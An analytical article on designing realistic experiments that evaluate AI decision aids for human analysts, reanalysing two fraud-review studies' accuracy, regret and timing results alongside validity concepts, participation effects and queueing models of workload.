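# Making experiments with human analysts resemble live work: workload, stress and participant behaviour in evaluations of AI aids

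## What analyst experiments are for and why their realism is questioned

Fraud reviewers, radiologists and security analysts decide one case after another, and many now have help from an AI system, such as a risk score, a recommendation or a written explanation. Employers and researchers run experiments to find out whether this help makes decisions better or faster. The results can guide live work, where decisions take effect, only if people behave in the experiment roughly as they do on the job. There is some reason to doubt that they do. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) asked three professional fraud analysts to review online purchases with and without AI help, and interviewed them afterwards. One analyst said the experiment was much less stressful than real review because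 there were far fewer transactions to review in the time allotted.

A single remark from one of three analysts is weak evidence. All three also said they had treated the transactions as they would a client's, which the researchers took as a sign that the experiment matched the job. That statement and the remark may well both be true, because an analyst can follow the usual steps in the usual order and still spend longer on each one when no backlog is building up.

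### The queue and the experiment

An analyst works through a queue of cases awaiting a decision, and a model often determines which cases enter it. At the online merchant in the study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, a model gives every transaction a fraud score between 0 and 1,000. The system automatically approves transactions that score under 500 (82.1% of the total) and declines those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the transactions in between, along with some that the merchant's own rules flag. They look at the addresses, the items, the buyer's device and location, and the card's history, then approve the purchase, decline it or escalate it to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer.

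Because of this sorting, analysts mostly see the cases the model is least sure about. A score that separates fraudulent from legitimate purchases very well overall may do so poorly within the review band. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), which reports an earlier experiment at the same merchant, suggests this as a reason why the analysts decided less accurately once they could see the score.

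An AI aid is whatever a model shows the analyst, and an experiment on one compares arms, or conditions that differ in what appears on the screen. One arm might show only the transaction data, another might add the model's score, and a third might also add an explanation listing the features that raised or lowered the score. The researchers then compare how often analysts decide correctly, how long they take and how often they escalate. The choice of arms limits what the researchers can conclude. Amarasinghe and colleagues point to a study in which five anaesthesiologists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery, first from their own knowledge and then with a model and its explanations. The doctors did better with the help, but no arm showed them the model's prediction without the explanations, so the researchers could not tell whether the explanations contributed anything.

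### Three levels of evaluation

Experiments with professionals are expensive, and much research on AI explanations doesn't include them. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts methods for evaluating explanations into three levels, which apply equally well to other AI aids.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants. A researcher computes a formal property that stands in for quality, such as how few features a model uses. This is cheap and suits immature methods, but someone has to show separately that the property matters to users.

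Human-grounded evaluation has people, usually lay people, do a simplified task. A common one is forward simulation, in which participants see a case and an explanation and predict the model's output. The approach gives researchers a large pool of participants and tight control over the task. However, guessing a model's output is not part of a fraud analyst's job, and Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which performance at forward simulation did not predict how well explanations helped people with a real task.

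In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the job that the AI aid is meant to support, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard success in such an evaluation as strong evidence because it directly tests what the system is supposed to achieve. Both fraud experiments are application-grounded, since they used real analysts, real transactions and a model the merchant was using.

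Even so, an application-grounded experiment can differ from live work. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow experiments in which experts do a simpler or partial version of the task, to save time and attract more volunteers. When experts do the full task, the conditions may still differ. The fraud analysts in the 2022 experiment reviewed past transactions, so approving a fraudulent one cost the merchant nothing. They told the researchers that at work their managers frequently change their priorities, for example asking them to focus on high-value purchases or to work faster in a busy season such as Black Friday. At work they are also told periodically which cases they got wrong, but in the experiment they were not. The three levels classify experiments by who takes part and what task they do, not by how many cases arrive, how quickly they arrive, or what happens after a mistake.

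### Ecological validity and realism

Ecological validity usually means how far behaviour in a study matches behaviour in the setting that the study should inform. Egon Brunswik, the psychologist who coined the term in the 1940s, meant the correlation between a cue that someone can perceive and the thing in the world that the cue indicates. In fraud review, the ecological validity of a mismatch between billing and shipping address would be its correlation with fraud. Brunswik had a separate idea for generalising from experiments, representative design, which requires an experimenter to specify the target conditions first and then sample tasks and situations from them. *Keep it real*, an article on methods in cognitive neuroscience, recounts his complaint that psychologists sample their subjects so as to generalise to a population but seldom do the same with stimuli and tasks. The two ideas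 have since been conflated. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, find the modern notion of ecological validity ill-formed and ask researchers to specify the particular context that interests them, since "the real world" has no defined properties to which a result could generalise. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, accepts both meanings, arguing that the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment itself. For example, if researchers fill a test set with crude frauds, an address mismatch becomes a better guide than it is at work, and analysts who rely on it will look more skilled than they are.

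The advice from Holleman and colleagues is more useful to someone designing an experiment, whichever word they prefer. "Realistic" is too vague to act on, but an experimenter can build a task with "forty transactions an hour, with the usual share of fraud" and check that it matches that description.

Engineers have also begun to question the term "ecological validity". Pinson, Janowski and Gross (2025), in *Reasons to Replace Term Ecological Validity with Terms Mundane Realism and External Validity*, examined 118 engineering papers with the term in the title or abstract. Of these, 37% never used it in the body of the paper, and another 31% used it without defining it. Their more serious objection is that the term merges the realism of a method with the validity of its results. Readers then assume that a more lifelike set-up must give results that generalise better, which researchers have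 to show case by case.

*Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, a study of lie detection, describes three kinds of realism. Mundane realism is the extent to which the events in an experiment are likely to occur outside the laboratory. Experimental realism is the extent to which participants are involved in the session and take it seriously. The social psychologists Elliot Aronson and J. Merrill Carlsmith distinguished these two in the 1960s. Psychological realism, added later, concerns whether the same mental processes are at work in the experiment as outside it.

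An experiment can have some of these kinds of realism and lack others. A fraud experiment that copies the merchant's review screen and uses its actual transactions has a good deal of mundane realism, and it has experimental realism too if the analysts work through it conscientiously. But it may lack psychological realism if analysts read the whole page in the study and only glance at two or three fields at work. A plain screen with a demanding pace might bring out the habits of a busy shift better than an exact replica with time to spare. Copying the look of the job is therefore not obviously the best use of a limited budget.

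### Absolute and relative validity

No study setting will match live work in every respect, so it helps to ask how close a match a given decision requires. Researchers who use driving simulators distinguish between absolute and relative validity. According to *Beyond Basics*, an article on how well simulators reproduce real driving, a simulator has absolute validity when measures of driving in it do not differ statistically from the same measures on the road. It has relative validity when a factor has the same influence in both places, even if the numbers differ. In the article's example, drivers may weave more in the simulator than on the road whether drunk or sober, but the simulator still has relative validity if alcohol worsens their driving similarly in both.

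*Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance* measured how much the car wandered within its lane after drivers took a placebo or one of two doses of dronabinol, a form of the active substance in cannabis. With placebo, the figure was 19.58 cm on the road and 20.27 cm in the simulator; with the higher dose, it was 22.05 cm and 23.27 cm. The difference between road and simulator was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.71), which the researchers took as support for absolute validity. However, failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, and the fewer the drivers, the weaker the support.

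The same experiment also measured how long drivers took to react when the car in front changed speed. This measure lacked absolute validity, because drivers reacted faster in the simulator than on the road (p = 0.03). The evidence for relative validity was mixed. The higher dose lengthened the average delay by 0.45 seconds on the road and 0.44 seconds in the simulator, but the lower dose lengthened it by 0.95 seconds on the road and only 0.12 seconds in the simulator. The drug's effect did not differ significantly between the two settings (p = 0.40), but that result alone does not show how far apart the figures for the lower dose were.

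The same reasoning applies to analysts. Suppose a model's score cuts the average decision from 80 seconds to 50 in an experiment, and from 60 to 30 in live work. The experiment overstates both times by 20 seconds but measures the 30-second saving correctly. A manager can therefore use it to decide whether to show the score, but not to work out how many people to hire. *Guiding Framework for Driver Assessment Using Driving Simulators* describes relative validity as sufficient for many applications, and *Correspondence between Simulator and On-Road Drive Performance* reports that the available evidence supports only limited absolute validity for simulators. Most experiments on AI aids should probably aim for relative validity too, since their purpose is to compare experimental arms.

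A relaxed study setting may distort the comparison between arms even if it is equally relaxed in all of them, because some arms give the analyst more to read and spare time may matter more there. Amarasinghe and colleagues noticed that at least some of their analysts checked the values in the explanations against the transaction data, which they might not have had time to do in live review. The researchers thought this might account for some of the slower decisions in the arms with explanations. If they are right, the low workload distorted the comparison that the experiment was set up to make, and the relative validity of that result is in doubt.

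### How taking part changes behaviour

The analysts may have had another reason for the extra checking. They knew they were in a study of explanations, and they may have thought that a good participant should examine the explanations carefully.

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, called such influences demand characteristics, meaning all the cues that convey an experiment's hypothesis to the participant, including rumours about the research, the wording of the invitation, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. Orne argued that participants want the study to succeed and so try, largely unconsciously, to be a "good subject". Acquaintances whom his team asked to do five push-ups as a favour asked why, while those who had first agreed to take part in an experiment asked where. In pilot work for a study of hypnosis, the team was looking for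 a task that people would soon abandon, and gave them some 2,000 sheets of random digits to add up, at 224 additions a sheet. The experimenter gave up first, after five and a half hours. Orne called this work highly informal, with three or four people in each group, so it illustrates compliance but does not measure it.

Some of Orne's observations apply closely to analyst experiments. He noted that participants who are tested again after some treatment can infer that the experimenter expects a change. In both fraud experiments, analysts saw the data alone, then with the score added, and then with the explanations as well, so they could hardly miss which additions interested the researchers. The effect does not necessarily favour the hypothesis, since Orne suspected that participants who see too plainly what the experimenter wants may lean the other way in an effort to be honest. He later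 discussed experiments with apparently dangerous instructions, and observed that participants complied because they assumed, correctly, that the researchers had taken safeguards. Fraud analysts reviewing past transactions can likewise assume that their mistakes will not harm any customer.

The Hawthorne effect is the broader and looser idea that people change their behaviour because they know someone is studying them. The name comes from a telephone equipment factory near Chicago, where a group of workers became more productive under close observation between 1924 and 1933. Research reports often use the effect to explain away disappointing results. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) found 19 studies designed to measure it, nearly all in the health sciences. Twelve gave statistically significant evidence of some effect. Pooling the 14 studies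 with yes-or-no outcomes, the reviewers estimated that being studied multiplied the odds of the behaviour in question by 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30). The five randomised trials in that pool gave an estimate of 1.06, with an interval that included 1, meaning no effect. The reviewers warned against trusting these averages because the studies differed so much in what they did to participants and what they found. They concluded that taking part in research can change behaviour, but that there is no single Hawthorne effect and the size of any change depends heavily on task and context. *Research participation effects* (McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne, 2014) proposed the wider term in its title as a replacement.

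A designer therefore has no standard Hawthorne correction to subtract, and cannot safely assume that the effect cancels out between arms. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of posters and pamphlets promoting flu vaccination in doctors' waiting rooms. Vaccination rose in both arms while public health data indicated a fall, and the researchers wondered whether the trial itself had caused the rise. If a study makes everybody more careful, the comparison between arms may still be valid, but the difference may also shrink, because people who are already taking more care than usual leave an AI aid fewer mistakes to prevent. The evidence on professionals at work is especially mixed. The observational studies of health-care staff in the 2014 review gave conflicting results on the size of the effect, and the three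 studies of health professionals that had control groups found no effect.

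## Two fraud-review experiments in the same setting

Jesus and colleagues published the first fraud experiment in 2021. Amarasinghe and colleagues released the second as a preprint in 2022, with the same merchant, fraud model and three professional analysts. Four researchers from the fraud-detection company Feedzai worked on both. The second team wanted to remove what it considered unrealistic simplifications in the first experiment, and it got the opposite result on whether analysts decide more accurately when they can see the model's score. Seeing the score lowered their accuracy from 62.0% to 51.0% in the first experiment and raised it from 76.6% to 82.2% in the second.

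### The shared design

In both experiments, analysts reviewed transactions from the review band in three stages: with the data alone, then with the model's score, and then with an explanation of the score as well.

Three standard methods, LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, produced the explanations by estimating how far each feature of a transaction pushed the model's score up or down. The screen listed the six features with the largest contributions, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away from it. All three methods used the same layout but often listed different features. In the 2021 experiment, LIME's explanations included only 34 of the model's 111 features, and its most common feature appeared in 89.7% of them. TreeInterpreter's explanations included 107 features and shared fewer than a quarter of their features with LIME's for the same transactions.

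Each of the three analysts worked in every arm, because three were too few to split into a group that saw the score and a group that did not. The arms contained different transactions. One analyst was much quicker than the others, and having everyone work in every arm kept that analyst from making a single arm look fast. However, all three went through the arms in the same order, so practice could have affected the later ones.

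### What the second experiment changed

| | 2021 experiment | 2022 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions per arm | 200 without explanations, 300 for each explanation method | 500 |
| Share of fraud | 50%, by resampling | 15%, the actual share |
| Possible decisions | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate |
| Main measure of correctness | Accuracy | Percent Dollar Regret |
| Explanation arms | LIME, TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter | The same, plus random and irrelevant explanations |
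| Questions after each decision | Only in the explanation arms | In every arm |
| Interviews | None | All three analysts |

The two additional arms served as placebos. In one, the explanation listed features the researchers picked at random from the model. In the other, it listed true but useless facts, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp or the last two digits of the card number. If these explanations changed the analysts' behaviour as much as real ones did, the content of the real ones was very unlikely to be the cause.

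With its larger arms, the second experiment measured wrongly declined purchases more precisely than the 2021 experiment, but it had fewer chances to measure whether analysts missed fraud. At 15% fraud, an arm of 500 transactions contains about 75 frauds, whereas the arms of the 2021 experiment had about 100 or 150.

Some conditions stayed artificial. The analysts did the work around their jobs, for a few hours a week, and the merchant already knew the outcomes of the transactions they reviewed. The changes made the cases, decisions and scoring more like live work, but they didn't make the pace more realistic.

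### How far the accuracy results conflict

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, so it depends on the mix of cases as well as on the analysts' skill. In the first experiment, analysts with transaction data alone caught 35.9% of the frauds (their recall) and wrongly declined 15.7% of the legitimate purchases (their false positive rate). The same rates would give higher accuracy in a set with less fraud, because the analysts were right more often about legitimate purchases than about frauds.

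If the 2021 analysts' recall and false positive rate had stayed the same at the true fraud share, their accuracy with data alone would have been 77.0% (15% of 35.9 plus 85% of 84.3). The middle column below shows this figure for each arm.

| Arm | Accuracy, 2021 (%) | 2021 reweighted to 15% fraud (%) | Accuracy, 2022 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0 | 77.0 | 76.6 |
| Score | 51.0 | 72.1 | 82.2 |
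| Score and LIME | 58.6 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 59.7 | 79.5 | 81.9 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5 | 78.1 | 80.9 |

After reweighting, accuracy in the two data-only arms is almost the same, which suggests that analysts without the model were about as good in one experiment as in the other. Reweighting also overturns one of the first experiment's main findings. Jesus and colleagues reported that analysts were most accurate with data alone, but at 15% fraud all three explanation arms would have been more accurate.

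The effect of the score shrinks from a fall of 11 points to a fall of about 5, whereas the second experiment found a rise of 5.6. Part of the original fall also arose because the score arm happened to draw a larger share of frauds. The percentages that Jesus and colleagues report fit 92 frauds among 200 transactions in the data-only arm and 104 among 196 in the score arm. Analysts missed most frauds, so the arm with more of them was bound to look worse.

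Chance may account for much of the rest. The fall in accuracy in 2021 had a p-value of 0.08, which is significant only because the researchers had set their threshold at 0.10. If the data are reweighted and every decision is treated as independent, a rough 90% interval for the effect of the score runs from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 3. The true interval is probably wider, because three people made all the decisions. It is therefore doubtful that the score made the 2021 analysts less accurate at all. The evidence for the rise in 2022 is somewhat firmer (p = 0.03).

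If the reversal is real, several of the changes could have caused it. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that a set with half its cases fraudulent clashed with what the analysts had come to expect at work. That would explain poor performance in general, but it does not directly explain why the score made things worse, since the analysts faced the same mix with and without it. The score may have misled them because resampling raised the fraud rate among transactions with the same score. If one in ten transactions with a given score is fraudulent in live work, almost four in ten would be in a set resampled from 15% to 50% fraud. Analysts who had learned to regard that score as fairly safe would then approve too much fraud. Recall did drop from 35.9% to 25.0% when the score appeared, but analysts also declined more legitimate purchases, which undue trust in low scores would not explain.

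The option to escalate, added in 2022, may also have mattered. In 2021 an analyst who could not decide had to guess, and the score may have influenced those guesses in particular. By 2022 the same three people had also gained experience, both at work and in the first experiment, and they now answered questions about their confidence after every decision, even when they saw only the data. Because all of this changed at once, the reversal cannot be attributed to any one change. To isolate the effect of the fraud share, for instance, the researchers would have needed two sets of arms that differed only in that share.

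Jesus and colleagues found that accuracy was between 5.5 and 8.7 points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but they reported that the difference was not statistically significant. They had planned for an effect size of 15, presumably in percentage points, so their experiment could easily have missed a real gain as small as the one they observed. It therefore left the value of explanations open, although the second paper describes the gain as statistically significant. The second experiment did not find the same pattern, but that falls short of refuting the first.

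### Percent Dollar Regret

Amarasinghe and colleagues devised Percent Dollar Regret, the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions, because they wanted a measure closer to what the merchant cares about. It weights each error by the value of the transaction and the kind of mistake, whereas accuracy counts wrongly declining an order for socks and missing a fraud on a laptop as one error each.

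To set the weights, the researchers examined the merchant's data and consulted the analysts. They valued an approved legitimate sale at its price plus three times that price in future business, so a 100-dollar sale counts as 400 dollars. They chose three because customers came back 2.3 times within a year on average and they wanted to cover several years. If an analyst blocks a legitimate sale, the customer may still pay with another card, so the researchers assume only a 50% chance that the merchant loses the sale. They also assume a 10% chance that it loses the customer's future business. For a 100-dollar sale, the expected loss is 50 dollars plus 10% of 300, or 80 dollars.

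A missed fraud costs more. The merchant loses the goods, refunds the real cardholder and pays a surcharge to the card processor, and it may attract more fraudsters and later penalties. The researchers put the total at three times the value of the transaction, so a missed 100-dollar fraud costs 300 dollars. A correctly blocked fraud brings neither gain nor loss. With these weights, the measure is:

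Percent Dollar Regret = (0.8 × value of blocked legitimate sales + 3 × value of missed frauds) ÷ (4 × value of all legitimate sales)

The printed formula has a sign error. The paper sets alpha, the weight for a missed fraud, to -3 but then adds it to the losses, so as written, missing a fraud would reduce the merchant's regret. The paper's description of the costs makes clear that the weight should be 3.

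A batch of 100 transactions of 100 dollars each, 15 of them fraudulent, illustrates the regret measure. The 85 legitimate sales could bring in 34,000 dollars. With data alone, analysts in the second experiment missed 51.4% of frauds and blocked 18.7% of legitimate sales. At those rates, they would lose about 2,310 dollars to fraud and 1,270 to blocked sales in this batch, a regret of 10.5%. With the score, they missed 50.7% of frauds and blocked 12.0% of legitimate sales, which would give a regret of 9.1%. Real transactions differ in value, so the actual regret was 9.5% with data alone and 8.9% with the score. The difference between these two figures was not significant.

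The score raised accuracy by 5.6 points but barely changed regret. Analysts who saw it blocked fewer legitimate customers, a mistake that counts less toward regret, and missed about as much fraud as before. A merchant more worried about insulting good customers would value this change more. The researchers tried a range of values for each weight, and no combination produced a significant difference in regret between arms.

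The new measure also does not explain why the two experiments disagree. Applying the error rates from the 2021 experiment to the same batch raises regret from 11.6% with data alone to 13.8% with the score, so the merchant would still have done worse with the score. These regret figures are as uncertain as the accuracy figures behind them.

### Where the time saving came from

The second experiment's firmest result is that mean decision time fell from 79.2 to 51.3 seconds with the score (p = 0.0001). Amarasinghe and colleagues concluded that the model helped analysts decide faster. However, these times include more than the analyst's own work, because the researchers added 600 seconds to every escalated case to allow for the senior analyst's investigation. They confirm in the version published at the 2024 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence that they calculated mean decision times with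 this penalty.

Escalations were rare, but each added a ten-minute penalty to a decision that otherwise took less than a minute. With data alone, analysts escalated 5.9% of transactions, which added 35.4 seconds to the average time. With the score, they escalated 2.2%, which added 13.2 seconds. Fewer escalations therefore account for 22.2 of the 27.9 seconds saved, or about 80%. The other 5.7 seconds came from the analysts' own time, which fell from 43.8 to 38.1 seconds.

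| Arm (2022 experiment) | Reported mean time (s) | Cases escalated (%) | Penalty in the mean (s) | Time without penalty (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79.2 | 5.9 | 35.4 | 43.8 |
| Score | 51.3 | 2.2 | 13.2 | 38.1 |
| LIME | 57.7 | 2.6 | 15.6 | 42.1 |
| TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 2.8 | 16.8 | 48.8 |
| TreeSHAP | 67.3 | 3.2 | 19.2 | 48.1 |
| Random features | 56.3 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant features | 62.2 | 1.6 | 9.6 | 52.6 |

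The researchers did note that fewer escalations contributed significantly to the gain in speed, and it is reasonable to count a senior analyst's time. But they based the escalation penalty on what analysts told them, not on timed cases. Their sensitivity analysis also considered penalties of zero and 1,800 seconds. The score would save about 6 seconds per case with no penalty and 72 with the 1,800-second penalty. The analysis could not show this difference because it tested Percent Dollar Regret, which does not include the penalty.

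The two components lead a manager to different decisions, because fewer escalations save senior analysts' time and the 5.7-second drop saves time for the analysts working through the queue. The published tests concern the combined time, so they do not establish that the 5.7-second drop is more than chance. In the 2021 experiment, where nobody could escalate, the score cut the analysts' own average time from 59.5 to 44.6 seconds, a much larger saving.

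The penalty also affects the comparison between explanations. In the reported times, analysts took between 6.4 seconds (LIME) and 16.0 seconds (TreeSHAP) longer with explanations than with the score alone. The differences for TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter were significant, and remained so after adjustment for analyst and transaction value. Without the penalty, the slowdowns range from 4.0 to 10.7 seconds.

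Analysts also appeared to take 11 seconds longer with TreeSHAP than with random explanations, but the entire gap comes from escalations. They spent 48.1 seconds of their own time on a transaction with TreeSHAP and 49.1 with random explanations, and were slowest with irrelevant ones. The researchers suggested that analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the time they reached the random ones, which came last. If so, their own times should have fallen.

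### What the analysts said about explanations

Analysts reported more confidence with explanations, but their decisions did not measurably improve. After each decision they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They chose the top rating for 12% of transactions with data alone, 24% with the score, and 27%, 33% and 36% with explanations from TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME respectively. The escalation rate did not change significantly, although more confident analysts should escalate less. Analysts caught 38% to 41% of frauds with the three real explanation methods and 49% with the score alone, but with about 75 frauds in an arm, that difference was not significant either.

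In interviews, the three analysts described using the explanations in different ways, which helps explain the slower decisions. One found that the explanations could point to data worth a further look, but considered them carefully only if they kept agreeing with experience. Another stopped using explanations that made no sense, and became much faster as a result. The third read the explanations carefully and checked them, and expected to get faster as trust grew. All three wanted explanations that were easier to verify, and one asked for the important information in a single window to avoid scrolling.

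The researchers also wanted to learn how far the experiment departed from daily work, and in the preprint they cite the interviews as evidence of its realism. The supplement gives weaker support. In it, the analysts say they worked as they would for a client, but it also includes the remark about lower stress and the researchers' observation that some analysts may have checked explanations more than they would at work. The researchers recommended reminding participants to treat the cases like any others and to pursue their usual targets.

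The 2024 version leaves out all of these remarks. It keeps the analysts' suggestions for better explanations and, as a limitation, their comment that they had received no feedback on their performance. It also says the study "closely reflects the deployment context". Someone who reads only the conference paper would have no reason to suspect that the pace had been unusual, although pace is directly relevant to one of its main findings.

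### Which findings a faster pace could change

The slowdown from explanations is the result most likely to change in live work, because at least one analyst was reading more thoroughly than the job may allow. Faced with a backlog, that analyst might skip unhelpful explanations, as a colleague did, and most of the slowdown would disappear. The placebo arms make this more plausible. Analysts spent about 14 more seconds of their own time when the explanation listed irrelevant facts, and people under pressure would have good reason to drop that reading first. Some of the delay could remain, since a longer page takes more scrolling. Employers should not reject explanations because of the 6 to 16 second slowdown, at least until someone has measured it at a working pace.

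The time saved by the score could also differ in live work, though its direction seems more likely to hold. Analysts who already skim the page have less reading time to save. Most of the reported saving came from escalations, so it also depends on how readily analysts escalate cases when they are busy. A rushed analyst might escalate doubtful cases more often to clear the queue, or less often if the senior analysts were overloaded too.

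The lack of time pressure casts less doubt on the finding that explanations did not improve decisions. Analysts had time to study the explanations, check them against the data and change their minds, but did no better than with the score alone. Analysts under time pressure are unlikely to get more out of the same explanations.

One good objection is that an explanation may be more useful for directing attention than for providing new information. A list of the six most important features adds little for analysts who read the whole page and will see those features anyway, but it could direct analysts who have time for only a few fields to better ones than they might otherwise choose. The 2022 experiment could not have detected this benefit because it did not put analysts in that position.

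### A follow-up with simulated analysts

In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the analysts with machine-learning models. For each explanation method, they trained a model to predict fraud from the transaction, score and explanation that the analysts had seen. Another model received no explanation. The models test whether an explanation contains information that helps to predict fraud, so researchers can use them to screen explanations with little effort before asking professionals for their time. The models do not imitate how an analyst thinks.

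No explanation method clearly beat the model without explanations. Simulated regret was 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with TreeSHAP and 10.3% with LIME, compared with 9.7% without an explanation, and the intervals overlapped widely. Martin and colleagues regard this as agreement with the human experiment, though they acknowledge that their samples were small. The results agree only in that neither experiment found a difference, and neither could have detected a modest one.

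Their results also depend on which transactions fall into each arm. They calculated the regret of the merchant's original fraud model, working without an analyst, on the transactions from each explanation arm. The same model had a regret of 10.2% on the TreeInterpreter transactions and 16.4% on the LIME ones. The analysts' own regret in the 2022 experiment was also highest with LIME, at 11.6%, compared with 10.0% for TreeInterpreter. The LIME arm may have contained harder or costlier cases. Since chance differences between arms can change regret by six points, an experiment of this size cannot rule out that an explanation helps or harms by one or two points.

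In a second test, Martin and colleagues withheld the transaction data and trained models on only the score and the six listed features. Regret hardly changed with TreeInterpreter, going from 7.1% to 7.2%, but it rose from 8.1% to 9.7% with TreeSHAP and from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME. For TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP, the six features held most of the useful information in a transaction with 112 features. The researchers proposed showing analysts only the score and explanation to save time.

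It is less certain whether people could work that way. Martin and colleagues asked the three analysts to rate, from 0 to 4, how much each feature mattered for various reasons to suspect or clear a transaction. The features in the explanations averaged only 2.1 to 2.2 for fraudulent transactions and 1.2 to 1.3 for legitimate ones, where analysts tend to consider everything similarly important. Analysts would therefore have to give up information they now rely on. Martin and colleagues also warned that people may diverge from the models because they lack the time to examine each piece of information as carefully. This warning applies most to busy shifts, when a shortcut would be most useful, but neither experiment observed analysts during one.

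## Describing the live job and deciding which differences matter

Amarasinghe and colleagues described the merchant's rules and decisions in detail but didn't report how many cases an analyst clears per hour of live work. Readers therefore can't tell whether the participants had a little more time than usual or several times as much. Researchers who measure the job before designing the experiment will have that figure and can then decide which differences from live work are worth the money to remove.

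### Building the profile

Much of the profile comes from timestamps that the case system already records. The rest requires someone to sit with the analysts and talk to their managers.

| Feature of the job | Where to find it |
|---|---|
| Cases per hour and per shift | Time each case entered the queue, by hour and weekday |
| Handling times | Times of opening and deciding each case, checked by observation |
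| Backlog and waiting | Number of undecided cases every few minutes; time from arrival to opening |
| Deadlines | Contracts, regulations and the log of expired cases |
| Interruptions | Observation, with call and chat logs |
| Base rate | Confirmed outcomes, such as disputed payments |
| Options | Decision log: share approved, declined and escalated |
| Tools | Observation of the screens and outside sources analysts consult |
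| Feedback | Quality-review records and analysts' accounts |
| Performance targets | Dashboards, managers' messages and interviews |

Raw logs can overstate the time spent on a case, because the interval between opening and deciding it includes phone calls and lunch, and an analyst may keep several cases open at once. Observing a few shifts will show how much time to subtract. Because analysts may work differently when someone is watching, the observer should compare the logs from those shifts with logs from other days.

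The profile of the live job also depends on the period it covers. The transactions in the two fraud experiments date from 26 September to 20 November 2019 and stop nine days before Black Friday, so a profile based on those weeks would describe the ordinary autumn workload and miss the peak. Averages over a whole team can also hide differences between analysts. The analysts said that some of them specialise in high-value purchases or in a particular region, and each specialism may need its own profile.

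The base rate of fraud is hard to establish because a merchant finds out whether a payment was fraudulent mainly when it lets the payment through. A team can estimate the rate among blocked payments by having senior analysts investigate a random sample of them.

Published figures are of limited help in estimating the pace of live work. In *PixSim*, Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) simulated fraud control on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. They took the review deadline from regulations, which let a bank hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night before it goes through. They took the weekly pattern from central bank data, in which 8% of transfers fall on a Sunday and 17% on a Friday. But they found no public source for how long an analyst takes to review an alert, so they assumed a median of six minutes. In the 2022 fraud experiment, analysts themselves spent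 between 38 and 53 seconds on a case. The two jobs involve different payments and possibly different investigations, so neither figure is a safe guide to another queue, and a security team should time its own alerts.

The six-minute assumption also shows why the profile needs the whole distribution of handling times. Zeimarani and colleagues used a skewed distribution, with most reviews fairly short and a few long. With their settings, the median is 6 minutes, the mean is about 7.2, and one review in ten takes more than 12.9. A designer who calculated workload from the median would underestimate it by a sixth.

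### Why waiting grows steeply as a team fills up

Utilisation is the share of available analyst time that arriving cases would fill. Suppose three analysts each take an average of 54 seconds per case. Each can clear about 67 cases an hour (3,600 ÷ 54), so the team can clear 200. Utilisation is then 0.90 if 180 cases arrive per hour and 0.45 if 90 arrive.

Halving the arrivals cuts the waiting by far more than half. The standard M/M/3 queueing model gives a rough idea of the difference. It assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times follow an exponential distribution, and that three analysts take cases from one queue in order of arrival. Let *a* be arrivals per hour times mean handling time in hours, and let ρ be utilisation, which is *a* ÷ 3. Then:

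Chance that a case has to wait = B ÷ (1 + a + a²/2 + B), where B = a³ ÷ (6 × (1 − ρ))

Mean wait in hours = chance of waiting ÷ (capacity per hour − arrivals per hour)

With 180 arrivals, *a* is 2.7 and B is 32.8, so 82% of cases wait. Dividing 0.82 by the spare capacity of 20 cases an hour gives 0.041 hours, or 147 seconds.

| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Cases that wait | Mean wait (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
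| 90 | 0.45 | 19% | 6 |
| 120 | 0.60 | 35% | 16 |
| 160 | 0.80 | 65% | 58 |
| 180 | 0.90 | 82% | 147 |
| 190 | 0.95 | 91% | 327 |
| 196 | 0.98 | 96% | 866 |

Waits grow this way because a team cannot save idle time from a quiet spell for a busy one. If a chance cluster leaves ten extra cases in the queue, a team with room for 20 more cases an hour needs about half an hour to clear them. At 190 arrivals an hour, the spare capacity is 10, so clearing the same backlog takes an hour, and another cluster may well arrive in that time. Specialisation lengthens waits further. If each of the three analysts had a separate queue of 60 cases an hour, utilisation would still be 0.90 but the mean wait would be about eight minutes.

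When alerts have deadlines, long waits lead to missed cases. Zeimarani and colleagues sized their simulated team of six for about 80% utilisation, and under one alert rule 2% of alerts expired before anyone had reviewed them. That share rose to 19% with five analysts, 59% with four and 77% with three. Scheduling also mattered. When they spread the original team's hours evenly over the day instead of following the pattern of arrivals, 52% of alerts expired.

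The formula assumes that analysts work at the same speed however long the queue is. Real analysts can see the backlog and may respond by hurrying, reading less or escalating more, so the formula is better for judging how much pressure a team faces than for predicting its waiting times. A relaxed experiment fails to produce these responses.

Many experiments give each participant a fixed batch of cases. The equivalent figure is then the number of cases times the mean handling time, divided by the time allotted. Sixty cases at 54 seconds each in a two-hour session give 0.45, and 120 give 0.90. The batch still differs from a live queue because participants can see its end and no new cases arrive while they work.

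### The job after the aid arrives

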